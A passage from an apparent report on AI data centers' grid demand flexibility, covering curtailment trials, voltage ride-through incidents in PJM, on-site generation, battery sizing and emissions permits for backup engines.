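| Flex 1 | 10% |
| Flex 2 | 25% |
| Flex 3 | 50% |

In one test mix, 14 of the 32 machines ran Flex 0 jobs. If every machine drew the same power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by 44% for the cluster to cut its demand by 25%. The result therefore depends heavily on how many users accept a flexible label. In Phoenix, the experimenters assigned the labels after consulting industry partners, and no paying customer had to agree to one.

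Emerald AI also had the advantage of measuring how much lower power slowed each job before the experiments began. A cloud company can't easily do this for work that customers submit without warning.

### What each method costs in lost work

**Lowering power limits** is the quickest method, taking effect within seconds. Every GPU has an adjustable power limit, and a lower limit makes the chip run more slowly without interrupting its job. In Phoenix, speed fell only modestly at limits near the chips' normal 400 watts but more sharply at lower limits. Mid-range limits slowed the early stages of training a new model more than they slowed fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, or answering requests. Each further megawatt of reduction therefore sacrifices more computing work than the last.

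**Pausing** saves much more power per machine. A training job regularly saves a copy of its progress, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume after a failure. To pause the job, the software saves a new checkpoint and stops the job. A three-hour pause therefore delays the job by three hours plus a little time to save and reload. Colangelo and colleagues treated this overhead as negligible, because training often runs for days or weeks and grid events are infrequent.

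A job loses more work when it stops suddenly than when it stops with notice. If a job on 10,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint once an hour, a sudden power cut erases half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 GPU-hours, on top of the time the job spends switched off. A few minutes' notice can prevent most of that loss. The Phoenix software could also keep a job running more slowly by moving it to fewer GPUs, which requires a checkpoint too.

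**Delaying batch work** suits jobs with loose deadlines, such as processing a large archive of documents overnight. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) models how rescheduling such work changes a data center's power use. The data center's software can immediately hold back jobs that haven't started without losing progress, but the delayed jobs build up into a backlog.

The backlog from a cut can take much longer to clear than the cut lasted. If computing falls in line with power, a 25% cut for nine hours leaves undone the work the whole site does in 2.25 hours. A data center with 5% of its capacity to spare would need 45 hours to catch up. If PJM called for another cut at noon the next day, 15 hours after the first one ended, two-thirds of the backlog would remain. Several such days in a row would push some jobs past their deadlines or force the owner to cancel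 them.

**Moving requests** to another site keeps the work going, but that site needs spare GPUs with the same model already loaded.

| Method | Suitable work | Speed | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power limits | Most jobs | Seconds | As long as users accept slower work | Slower jobs, especially with deep cuts |
| Pause and checkpoint | Training, fine-tuning | Time needed to save | Hours or longer | Progress missed during the pause |
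| Delay batch work | Jobs with loose deadlines | Immediate for jobs in the queue | Until deadlines arrive | A backlog |
| Move requests | Live user requests | Seconds to minutes | While another site has room | Spare hardware, sometimes slower replies |

### Live requests and the Virginia test

Training can slow down for an afternoon with little noticeable effect, but chatbot users are waiting for answers, so the Phoenix trial did not slow real-time services. If three-quarters of a data center's power went to live requests, the owner would have to stop all other work to cut demand by 25% without slowing those requests.

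In December 2025, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues tried to make live requests flexible by moving them from Ashburn, Virginia, to Chicago. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the test, which used two identical clusters of 80 GPUs. Each cluster drew 60 kW. The researchers lowered the power limit on the Ashburn GPUs to 375 watts over 15 minutes and kept it there for three hours. A load balancer, which directs each request to a cluster, detected that Ashburn had slowed and sent about 10% of its traffic to Chicago.

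Users would hardly have noticed. The average wait for the first word of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn and rose briefly in Chicago until more GPUs there came into use. However, a benchmarking program generated the requests, so the test did not include the surges and long conversations of real users.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization that works closely with utilities, runs a program of data center trials called DCFlex. EPRI's *DCFlex Data Center Flexible Load Initiative* (2026) reports that the demonstration moved up to 100% of the load in some tests.

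The test moved work from Ashburn to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW as the requests arrived. Both cities are in PJM's region, so moving work between them can relieve an overloaded line in Virginia but does much less for a shortage of power plants across PJM. Easing that shortage would require moving the work to another region, which may have little power to spare if the same heat wave or cold spell covers both.

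### How cooling follows

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a data center that computes less needs less cooling. Electricity use for cooling falls after a delay, because the building and its cooling water are still warm when the servers slow down. Some pumps and fans also have to keep running even when the servers are doing less work.

At a hypothetical 100 MW site, servers use 80 MW, cooling uses 15 MW, and lighting and electrical losses account for 5 MW. Cutting server power by 25% saves 20 MW at once. If cooling power eventually falls by the same share, the total saving is nearly 24 MW. An operator that promised to cut demand by 25 MW would be 5 MW short in the first few minutes and still about 1 MW short after cooling power fell. The trials in Phoenix and London measured power at the GPUs or the server racks, so their percentage cuts don't translate directly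 to a site's main meter.

A data center can also reduce its demand by using less power for cooling. It could chill water before an event and then run its chillers less, or let the rooms get slightly warmer for a while. EPRI says many of a data center's systems may be flexible, each within limits. Cooling can probably be cut least on very hot afternoons, when the grid most needs help. EPRI's program includes a trial in Dallas that combines flexible computing, flexible cooling and batteries.

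### The London trial and EPRI's classes

The London trial was harder than the one in Phoenix. Over five days in December 2025, EPRI and the British transmission company National Grid sent a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer GPUs more than 200 power targets across 22 events. Some came with no warning, and the control software did not know in advance which jobs would start or finish.

Williams and colleagues report that the cluster met every target:

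- In a re-enactment of a 2019 British power failure after a lightning strike, it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds.
- In other tests it cut 40% in about a minute.
- It held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours.

Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Emerald AI, which has an interest in good results. But National Grid, which sent the signals, also reports in *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* that the cluster reached the requested level each time. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch work, with no live requests. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed throughout a ten-hour event because the software slowed or delayed the others.

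EPRI used the trial to test a classification of flexible loads called Flex MOSAIC. EPRI wants planners to study a data center according to its class instead of assuming that it always needs full power.

| Class | Notice | Length of a cut | Use over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: critical peaks | A day ahead | Under 5 hours | About 1% |
| B: frequent peaks | A day ahead | Under 5 hours | About 5% or more |
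| C: prolonged | A day ahead | 24 hours or more | Under 10% |
| D: fast | Over 5 minutes | Under 2 hours | Over 8% |
| E: fully responsive | Over 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% |

Classes C and D add these abilities to those of A and B. PJM's call on 3 July would have been too long and too sudden for a Class A data center. A Class D data center could respond on such short notice, but only for two hours, and a typical shortage in PJM's simulations lasts three and a half to four hours. PJM's November proposal gives flexible customers five minutes to comply, which is at or beyond the limit of even Class E. A developer who plans for the easiest class could therefore find that the data center doesn't qualify for the services PJM offers.

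Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer, expects that developers who arrive ready to be flexible will get power sooner (*What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, 2026). That is likely only where the grid operator's studies account for flexibility. PJM's co-location rules, for example, don't speed up the study of firm contract demand.

### Google's agreements and the first large site

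Google has gone further than the trials by selling its flexibility to utilities. In March 2026 it announced signed agreements for 1 GW of data center demand response, according to the references in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the field. Indiana Michigan Power is the only one of the five utilities in PJM. The others are the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy.

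Google has contracted to cut one gigawatt, more than 7,000 times the power of the London cluster, but a contract is weaker evidence than a meter reading during a heat wave. Google also manages cloud computing work for a DCFlex trial in Lenoir, North Carolina. Because it owns the buildings and much of the work inside them, it can probably decide which jobs to delay more easily than a landlord who rents space to other companies.

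The first large test of Emerald AI's software should take place at a 96 MW NVIDIA data center in Virginia. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the data center would open later in the year if a series of pilots succeeded. NVIDIA names EPRI and PJM among its partners, and also has a pilot with the utility Silicon Valley Power at a data center in Santa Clara, California. EPRI expects to finish its current projects by mid-2028, so grid operators will have to settle many of their rules before the results are available.

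### From kilowatts to hundreds of megawatts

Small clusters run many jobs with different priorities, and the software in the Phoenix and London trials relied on that variety. A campus of several hundred megawatts might devote most of its GPUs to training one model. Those GPUs work in step, so slowing some of them holds up the rest. The owner has to slow or pause the whole run, and there may be few less important jobs to slow first. A large cloud data center could find it easier to cut demand, since its thousands of small jobs would give the software more to choose from than it had in either trial.

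The cuts in London also went no further than 40%, but a customer with interim or non-firm service may have to cut its demand to zero. The 400 MW data center in the earlier example, with 100 MW of firm service, would have to shed 75% of its load almost immediately if its plant tripped. Forty seconds is fast for software but too slow for that, so the site would need batteries to supply the load until the software cut it.

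A small trial also can't show how the grid would respond to a large cut. When the London cluster cut its power by 30%, it removed about 39 kW, less than a fast charger for one electric car may draw. The same cut at a 400 MW site would remove 120 MW from a few substations in well under a minute, and dozens of sites might receive the same instruction. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that at large sites the software would have to coordinate computing with cooling and the building's electrical systems. Tests at the 96 MW site and its successors will have to show how well that works and how the surrounding lines respond.

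### The controls that regulators ask for

Grid operators cannot rely on software they don't control, so regulators want additional equipment and data from large loads. Some of these requirements help operators plan, and others protect the grid when a data center fails to respond.

**Real-time telemetry** continuously sends a site's power draw to the operator. If the site is still drawing 380 MW when it should have cut its demand, the operator can see that within moments and call on other customers. Without telemetry, the operator might learn of the missed cut only from billing data.

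Grid operators use hourly forecasts to decide how much power to have ready. FERC brought up these forecasts in its June order because large loads can change their demand for reasons unrelated to the weather. In Phoenix, Emerald AI's model predicted the cluster's power use with a typical error of 4.5%. At a 400 MW site, a 4.5% error would be 18 MW. That model had detailed information about every job, though, and a forecast for the next day would probably be less accurate.

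**Remote disconnection** lets the operator or utility open a switch and cut the site off. It works even if the data center's software has crashed or its staff ignore the instruction. It is the most damaging method, because computing jobs lose their unsaved work unless a warning comes first.

**Automatic limits on withdrawals** keep a site within the amount it has reserved, even if its own plant fails too suddenly for anyone to respond by phone. PJM's co-location rules already require these limits.

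**Ramp limits** restrict how quickly demand may change. SPP limits large loads to 20 MW per minute, which gives power plants time to adjust their output. The limit also matters on ordinary days because, as *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* notes, AI work can cause large, rapid swings in power demand.

A ramp limit can conflict with a demand for speed. The table applies three rates of change to a 400 MW site.

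| Case | Change at a 400 MW site | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix terms: 25% in 15 minutes | 100 MW | About 7 MW per minute |
| London emergency: 30% in 40 seconds | 120 MW | 180 MW per minute |
| Full cut within PJM's proposed 5 minutes | 400 MW | 80 MW per minute |

Only the Phoenix rate is within SPP's limit. At 20 MW per minute, the site could shed 100 MW in five minutes and would need 20 minutes to reach zero. In an emergency the operator may well prefer the faster cut, so a tariff with both a ramp limit and a short deadline should state which one applies. The limit is more clearly useful when the emergency ends, because hundreds of megawatts coming back at once could cause another shortage.

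Total demand can change quickly even when each site stays within its own limit. If 20 large data centers respond to the same signal at 20 MW per minute each, demand changes by 400 MW per minute. An operator can avoid this by staggering its instructions, as PJM did with its groups of customers on 3 July.

### The sudden loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid at once without being instructed to. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, had failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches then tried to put the line back into service, which normally helps because most faults are brief. But this fault persisted, so each attempt made the voltage dip again.

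Data centers monitor the voltage and switch to backup power if it strays too far. Many also count disturbances and leave the grid after the third, which NERC (2025) calls a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. Each owner was sensibly protecting its own servers, but together they removed as much demand as one and a half large nuclear reactors produce.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* stresses that such losses can follow faults that the grid's protection clears normally. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but not for the loss of this much demand. According to NS Energy's account of NERC's findings, generation suddenly exceeds demand, which pushes the grid's frequency above 60 hertz. Voltage also rises quickly because less power flows through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or cause more of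 it to disconnect.

### A larger loss in July 2026

The grid came through the 2024 event, and a similar one in February 2025, without a blackout. On 22 July 2026 it lost about 3,800 MW in the same area, the largest such event in PJM's history. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and preliminary findings by the utility Dominion describe how it unfolded:

- At 7:56 a.m. a wire pulled loose from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, probably because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat.
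- The protection equipment cleared each fault within a twentieth of a second. The line tried to reconnect several times and failed.
- About 24 seconds after the first fault, 2,970 MW of data center load moved to backup power.
- That loss pushed the voltage up, and the high voltage drove away another 1,099 MW about a minute later.
- Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM ordered power plants to produce less and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 that NERC allows.
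- The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

The first loss came three seconds after one of the failed attempts to reconnect the line. That timing fits the counting logic NERC had described, although PJM says only that the cause was likely the data centers' response to voltage. Dominion told Reuters that the sites' own control systems had disconnected them (McLaughlin).

The most worrying part of the 2026 event is the second wave, in which data centers dropped off the grid because others had, and Dominion's data center clusters are still growing. Dominion's zone lost 22% of its demand within two minutes. Less than three weeks earlier, PJM had called for a larger cut of about 5,000 MW across its whole region, but with at least 30 minutes' notice and staggered start times. The size of a drop matters less than whether operators know when and where it will happen.

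A data center that meets its curtailment obligation by switching abruptly to backup power could cause the same rise in voltage as a fault. The switch helps the grid only if it is gradual or the grid operator has prepared for it.

### Ride-through rules as they stand

A ride-through rule typically sets how far the voltage may fall or rise, and for how long, before a site may disconnect from the grid. It can also set how quickly the site must return to its normal draw after the fault, because a site that stays connected but runs on batteries for several minutes affects the grid in much the same way as one that has disconnected.

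PJM's engineers think many data centers could stay connected through more grid disturbances than they do. According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said the sites "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault like the one in the July event. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect them during minor disturbances. It approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

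Texas has moved fastest with data centers. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state's Public Utility Commission approved the rules in July 2026. By mid-November the first sites built to the state's standard were about to open. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) takes this as proof that firm rules need not slow construction. Cooper runs ON.energy, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and the sites had yet to face a serious fault. But the example shows that some developers will build to a ride-through standard.

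On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centers and similar loads by the end of the year (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC's proposed standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

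According to Wharton's August account, the first stage would require transmission owners to set connection requirements for these sites and planners to collect the data they need to simulate the sites, including when a site disconnects and how it recovers. It would not set a minimum for ride-through, which is the most important requirement. A NERC working group has drafted a minimum, which regions could make stricter, and PJM expects it to become part of a standard in 2027.

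Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals for computational loads in November. Until FERC approves a minimum, PJM depends on utilities' connection requirements and on owners' willingness to change their settings.

A standard is easiest to apply before a site opens. PJM's David Souder said that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system". About 11,000 MW of data centers were already connected to PJM's grid by mid-October 2026, and a standard that covered only new sites would still let them disconnect at the next fault.

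## Generators and batteries at the data center

When a data center's own plant trips, batteries and standby generators can carry the load that software can't shed in time. Larger plants can supply a site all year, and developers have rushed to propose them. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centers, totaling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The research firm Cleanview counts 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction.

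### What each kind of equipment can do

The start and run times below are typical engineering values, and the delivery times for batteries and solar are rough estimates. The delivery times for large turbines and fuel cells come from Rabobank's *The sprint*, and those for diesel generators come from a university textbook, *Chapter 12. Comparative Analysis*. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found that many developers can install small turbines and engines in the same year or the next.

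| Equipment | Starts in | Runs for | Delivery in 2026 | Main permit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 10 to 30 minutes, or hours for combined cycle | As long as gas arrives | 3 to 7 years | Nitrogen oxides, often with a major-source permit |
| Small or mobile gas turbine | 5 to 10 minutes | As long as gas arrives | Often within 2 years | Nitrogen oxides, with a looser standard for temporary units |
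| Gas engine | 2 to 10 minutes | As long as gas arrives | Often within 2 years | Nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide |
| Fuel cell | Hours from cold | As long as gas arrives | As little as 90 days | Usually a lighter air permit |
| Battery | Under 1 second | Usually 2 to 4 hours | 1 to 2 years | Fire safety and zoning |
| Solar with storage | Under 1 second from the battery | Depends on sun and battery size | 1 to 2 years | Land use |
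| Diesel generator | About 10 seconds | 1 to 3 days on stored fuel | 1 to 3.5 years | Hours of use per year |

Large gas turbines are the most efficient gas option when a second turbine uses their exhaust heat, but they take the longest to deliver. Many smaller turbines are "aeroderivative", meaning they are adapted from aircraft engines. They start quickly but burn more gas per megawatt-hour.

Gas engines work like truck engines and come in small units. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock. Enchanted Rock's generators produce 0.5 MW each, so a deal of that size requires 600 to 1,000 of them.

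Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide, though they still emit carbon dioxide. The common type runs at a very high temperature and takes hours to warm up, so it is better suited to running all the time than for a few hours a year.

All four gas options are vulnerable to pipeline failures because few sites can store much gas. A diesel generator can still start when a pipeline has failed because its fuel is already in the tank. After a few days it depends on truck deliveries, which may be late if an ice storm caused the emergency.

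Solar panels need no fuel, but if they produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a 200 MW data center running around the clock needs 800 MW of panels just to match its yearly use. With eight hours of useful sun a day, its battery has to supply 200 MW for the other 16 hours, or 3,200 MWh, and a cloudy week in January would still drain a battery of that size.

Small nuclear reactors may be an option later. In the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) count 45 GW of agreements between data center companies and reactor developers, but expect the first projects only around 2030.

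### What the equipment costs

Rabobank puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per MWh, compared with $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. Rabobank's *The marathon* puts gas engines at roughly $107 per MWh at year five. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) shows that a plant's quoted price can understate the cost of supplying a site. A combined-cycle plant produces power for $47 per MWh, but the site's complete supply costs about $114 because it includes standby service and other things that the plant's price leaves out.

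Batteries and diesel generators need a different measure because they run so little. If batteries cost $300 per kilowatt-hour of storage, those in the solar example would cost $960 million, not counting the panels. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per MWh. At $4 a gallon, the fuel alone costs about $280 per MWh, which is expensive for daily use but tolerable for a few dozen hours a year.

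### Whether the equipment will arrive in time

The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centers at scale. The agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and that manufacturers are struggling to keep up. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues disagree in *US Grid Constraints* (2026). They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of this market, and argue that the turbine shortage was far easier to get around than many had feared, because makers of engines and fuel cells supplied alternatives. They expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Goldman Sachs's forecast is in between, with on-site power meeting a quarter to a third of the growth in data center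 demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026).

The low end of the IEA's range already appears to be out of date, since Cleanview counts 20.7 GW of plants running or under construction. Those plants are only 18% of the capacity developers have announced. The rest is weak evidence of what will be built, because announcing a plant costs little and a developer can drop it if a grid connection comes through.

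### Why rated power is not dependable power

A generator's rated power is what it can produce in good conditions when it is working. Every unit needs maintenance, and any unit can fail. Four 50 MW generators can fully power a 200 MW data center only when all four are running.

To keep going with one unit under repair and another failed, the site needs six units:

- Four units to carry the load: 4 × 50 MW = 200 MW
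- One unit under repair: 50 MW
- One failed unit: 50 MW
- Total to install: 300 MW

That is 50% more than the site's demand. Spencer and Singh report that reliable on-site gas power requires capacity 30% to 70% above demand, so the example is at about the middle of that range.

Whether six units are enough depends on how often they are out. The next table assumes that each is unavailable 5% of the time, for repairs or failures, and that outages are independent.

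| 50 MW units | Rated power | Hours a year with less than 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 MW | About 1,625 |
| 5 | 250 MW | About 198 |
| 6 | 300 MW | About 20 |
| 7 | 350 MW | About 2 |

A data center that wants power 99.9% of the time can accept just under nine hours of shortage a year. It needs at least seven units to meet that target. Smaller units provide more reliable power for the same equipment cost. With 25 engines of 10 MW each (250 MW in total), the data center would be short of power for about 11 hours a year. This is one reason a developer might prefer hundreds of small engines to a few efficient turbines.

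The assumption of independent outages is generous, because a loss of pipeline pressure would stop all the units together, however many there are.

Hot weather also reduces the output of every turbine at once, because warm air is thinner. If each 50 MW turbine can produce only 45 MW on a very hot afternoon, the four that remain in the first example supply 180 MW. The site then needs a seventh turbine or must cut its computing by 20 MW.

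A site without a grid connection also needs a battery to absorb swings in the servers' power draw, even if its generators have ample spare capacity. According to the IEA, AI servers can repeatedly change their draw by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. For 200 MW of servers, that is a change of over 100 MW, which is too fast for any turbine to follow.

A grid connection can replace some of the spare units, provided the data center has transmission service for the hours when it needs the grid.

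### Sizing a battery for a 60 MW cut

To cut its grid draw by 60 MW for four hours while keeping all its servers running, a data center would need a battery that can deliver 240 MWh (60 MW × 4 hours). Data centers' existing batteries are little help because they usually last only a few minutes, until the diesel generators start.

To deliver 240 MWh, the owner has to buy a larger battery. If the battery loses 5% of its energy when discharging and the owner never uses the last 5% of its charge, the site needs about 266 MWh. Batteries also lose capacity with age, so to deliver 240 MWh after falling to 80% of its original capacity, the battery has to start at about 332 MWh. At $300 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost around $100 million.

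If the event lasts 12 hours, the same 60 MW cut takes 720 MWh. An old battery with only 240 MWh left could supply 60 MW for four hours or 20 MW for the whole event. To meet its commitment, the data center would need another 480 MWh from elsewhere. A battery that could still cover all 12 hours when old would need a capacity of almost 1,000 MWh when new and would cost around $300 million.

Recharging gets harder as well. A full cycle loses 12% of the energy, so restoring 240 MWh takes about 273 MWh. After PJM's call of 3 July, which ended at 9 p.m., the owner could have recharged at 18 MW over the 15 hours before noon the next day. After a 12-hour event, only 12 hours remain before the next one could start. Restoring 720 MWh in that time takes about 68 MW, which is more than the cut. The grid may not be able to supply that much power during a long cold spell.

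A battery is therefore the right choice for the first seconds and the first few hours. For the remaining eight hours, the cheapest addition is usually the diesel generators the site already owns. They would burn about 34,000 gallons of fuel to produce 480 MWh. The fuel is affordable, but the air permit may not allow the generators to burn that much.

### When emergency engines may run

Most backup generators at data centers have permits as emergency engines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) holds these engines to looser emission standards because they are expected to run rarely. In exchange, federal rules restrict the reasons for running them.

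| Reason for running | Federal limit for emergency engines |
|---|---|
| Power failure at the site | No limit on hours |
| Emergency order from the Department of Energy | No limit on hours during the emergency |
| Problem on local lines, under five conditions | 50 hours a year |
| Testing and maintenance | 100 hours a year, including the 50 above |
| Regional shortage without an emergency order | Generally not allowed |
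| Avoiding high prices | Not allowed |

EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025) sets out the five conditions for the 50 hours. The local grid operator or balancing authority must dispatch the engine, and must do so to relieve a limit on local lines that could otherwise lead to overloads or a voltage collapse. The dispatch must follow an established reliability protocol, the power must stay on the site or support the local network, and records must be kept.

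The second condition matters most for data centers. It covers a shortage of wires, while PJM's main problem is a shortage of power plants. In 2013, EPA allowed emergency engines to run for emergency demand response within a 100-hour limit (EPA 2022), but a federal appeals court struck down that allowance in 2015.

EPA's example is Duke Energy's PowerShare Mandatory 50 program, in which the utility calls on customers' generators to prevent local emergencies. The program fits the rule well because Duke is both the utility and the local balancing authority. PJM's region-wide calls fit less well. Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2025) points out that the rules don't define "local balancing authority" or, in any detail, "emergency." A data center that PJM curtails under non-firm service would be unwise to base its compliance plan on the argument that its supply has failed, because it agreed to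 the interruption in advance.

Even a generous reading would allow only 50 hours, enough for five calls as long as PJM's longest call on 3 July. PJM had made calls on nine days by mid-October.

### Emergency orders in 2026

The Department of Energy can lift the limit on hours through an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes a 26 January order that let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generation. The department issued more orders in May, July and September because of heat. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* confirms that hours run under these orders count as emergency use and don't count against the 50 hours.

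Under the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), PJM could call on the generators only as a last resort before it started cutting off ordinary customers, or once it had reached that stage. Hospitals, 911 centers, water treatment plants and similar sites were exempt. PJM came close to using this authority on the evening of 2 July. According to the American Public Power Association, grid operators in Florida used backup generation in February under separate orders.

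The July order also states that a generator subject to it "shall not be considered a capacity resource". So a data center can't claim that its emergency diesels count as bringing its own supply.

The amount of backup power is large but easy to overstate. The Department of Energy estimates in *Energy Secretary Keeps the Mid-Atlantic Powered During Hot Weather Conditions* (2026) that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation remains available nationwide. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, found 10,500 diesel generators with nearly 27 GW of capacity at data centers in Northern Virginia alone, according to CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). Data centers across PJM's whole grid accounted for only about 11 GW of demand in October, so many of the generators must be spares. A site that can't export power also can't relieve the grid by more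 than its own demand.

### State permits and the choice of a cleaner engine

A state permit can be stricter than the federal rules. In September, PJM (2026) sent the Department of Energy a list of generating units with limits that could restrict their operation. The list includes a 1.5 MW diesel engine at an insurance company's office in Waukegan, Illinois, with a permit marked "Emergency Only". A 77 MW unit, also in Illinois, has limits on its total emissions over any 12-month period, so heavy use in July can reduce how much it can run in January.

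Permits can also limit hours indirectly. Regulators usually estimate an emergency generator's possible emissions by assuming it runs 500 hours a year. On that assumption, 60 MW of diesel engines emitting at the federal standard for large emergency units would produce about 210 tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel a year. A major-source permit brings tougher controls and a longer review, so an owner who wants to stay below the threshold for one can accept a lower cap on hours. That cap applies even when federal rules would allow more hours.

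A data center that expects regular curtailment is safer permitting its engines for non-emergency use from the start. New diesel engines permitted this way need exhaust treatment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides. The treatment adds cost and maintenance, but the owner can then run the engines through a nine-hour call without having to determine what kind of emergency it is. EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* also treats generator classification as an early decision, along with the site and the fuel.

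### Rules for plants that run all year

EPA made several changes in 2026 that help larger on-site plants. New emission standards for gas turbines took effect on 16 March, according to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). They include a looser nitrogen oxide limit for temporary units. Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as "Mobile Sources"* explains that the agency is also considering whether to treat some truck-mounted turbines as mobile sources. That change would let developers avoid the permits that large stationary plants need. In July, EPA (2026) announced that its Acid Rain Program does not apply to plants with no connection to the public grid.

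Two other changes were still proposals in October. One would let developers lay pipes, wiring and concrete pads before getting a major air permit (Jones 2026, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*). The other would end the federal requirement that states notify the public and invite comments before issuing air permits for smaller sources, including many backup generators. Daly (2026), in *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*, quotes a former EPA official who warns that some states could leave residents uninformed while neighboring states keep oversight.

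A federal program exempts plants with no grid connection but covers the same plants if they are connected. This gives owners an incentive to stay off the grid, even though a connected plant could help other customers in an emergency.

### Evidence on local pollution

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and diesel exhaust also contains fine soot. The timing of these emissions matters as much as the total amount, because grid emergencies often fall on hot, still days when the air is already polluted.

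In the battery example, the diesel engines run for eight hours and produce 480 MWh. The federal standard for emergency units allows them to emit up to 3.4 tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel over that time. Engines that meet the non-emergency standard would emit about a third of a ton of nitrogen oxides. One site's emissions are small for a region, but dozens of neighboring sites would receive the same instruction.

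Northern Virginia has the highest concentration of these engines. Amazon's permits there allow its backup generators to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant, according to Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). That figure is a legal maximum, so actual emissions can be much lower. If a permit is based on 500 hours of use and the engines run for 50, they emit a tenth of what it allows. The Environmental Protection Network, another advocacy group, argues that federal actions let on-site generators release dangerous emissions with fewer checks, according to Freedman's *Data center backup power contributes to health risks* (2026).

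Air measurements near a data center cluster during a long event would be better evidence. Until regulators publish some, concern about the engines is based on what they could emit. That is still a good reason to prefer cleaner engines at sites that plan to run them often.

Gas plants that run all year are cleaner than diesel for each megawatt-hour, but they run for thousands of hours. Few of the planned plants will use efficient combined-cycle turbines, so Newsroom America expects them to emit more than other gas plants.

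### Three large on-site plants

**xAI, Memphis.** Elon Musk's AI company has used dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis campus since 2024, some of them without permits, and the legal fight over them continues. xAI wanted power sooner than the usual process would provide it. When Tennessee could not deliver in time, the company turned to neighboring Mississippi, which let it build a gigawatt-scale plant, according to an earlier SemiAnalysis survey of on-site power. The turbines got the data center running quickly, but a developer who copies the approach risks a court order to shut them off, and a site with no other supply would then lose power.

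Google is installing 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines in Armstrong County, Texas, with no grid connection. SemiAnalysis describes Google as historically the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, so the project is a sign of how far the practice has spread. The plant avoids the wait for a connection and doesn't have to meet a grid operator's conditions. It doesn't worsen a regional shortage of power plants, but it can't send power to the grid during one.

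**Google, Wyoming.** Google plans 900 MW of Bloom Energy fuel cells and more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines. The combination makes sense because fuel cells can arrive in months, while large turbines take years. Speed is probably the main motive here too.

Some of these plants may be temporary. An owner who later gets a grid connection could keep the turbines as backup and use them to cut the site's draw at peaks, which would suit a flexible transmission service. Musfika Mishi of the consultancy BloombergNEF warns instead of "fossil fuel lock-in", in which plants meant to be temporary keep running for decades. Her warning is plausible wherever gas is cheap, because an owner who has already paid for the turbines will compare only their fuel and upkeep costs with the price of grid power.

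## Costs, contracts and the choice between the options

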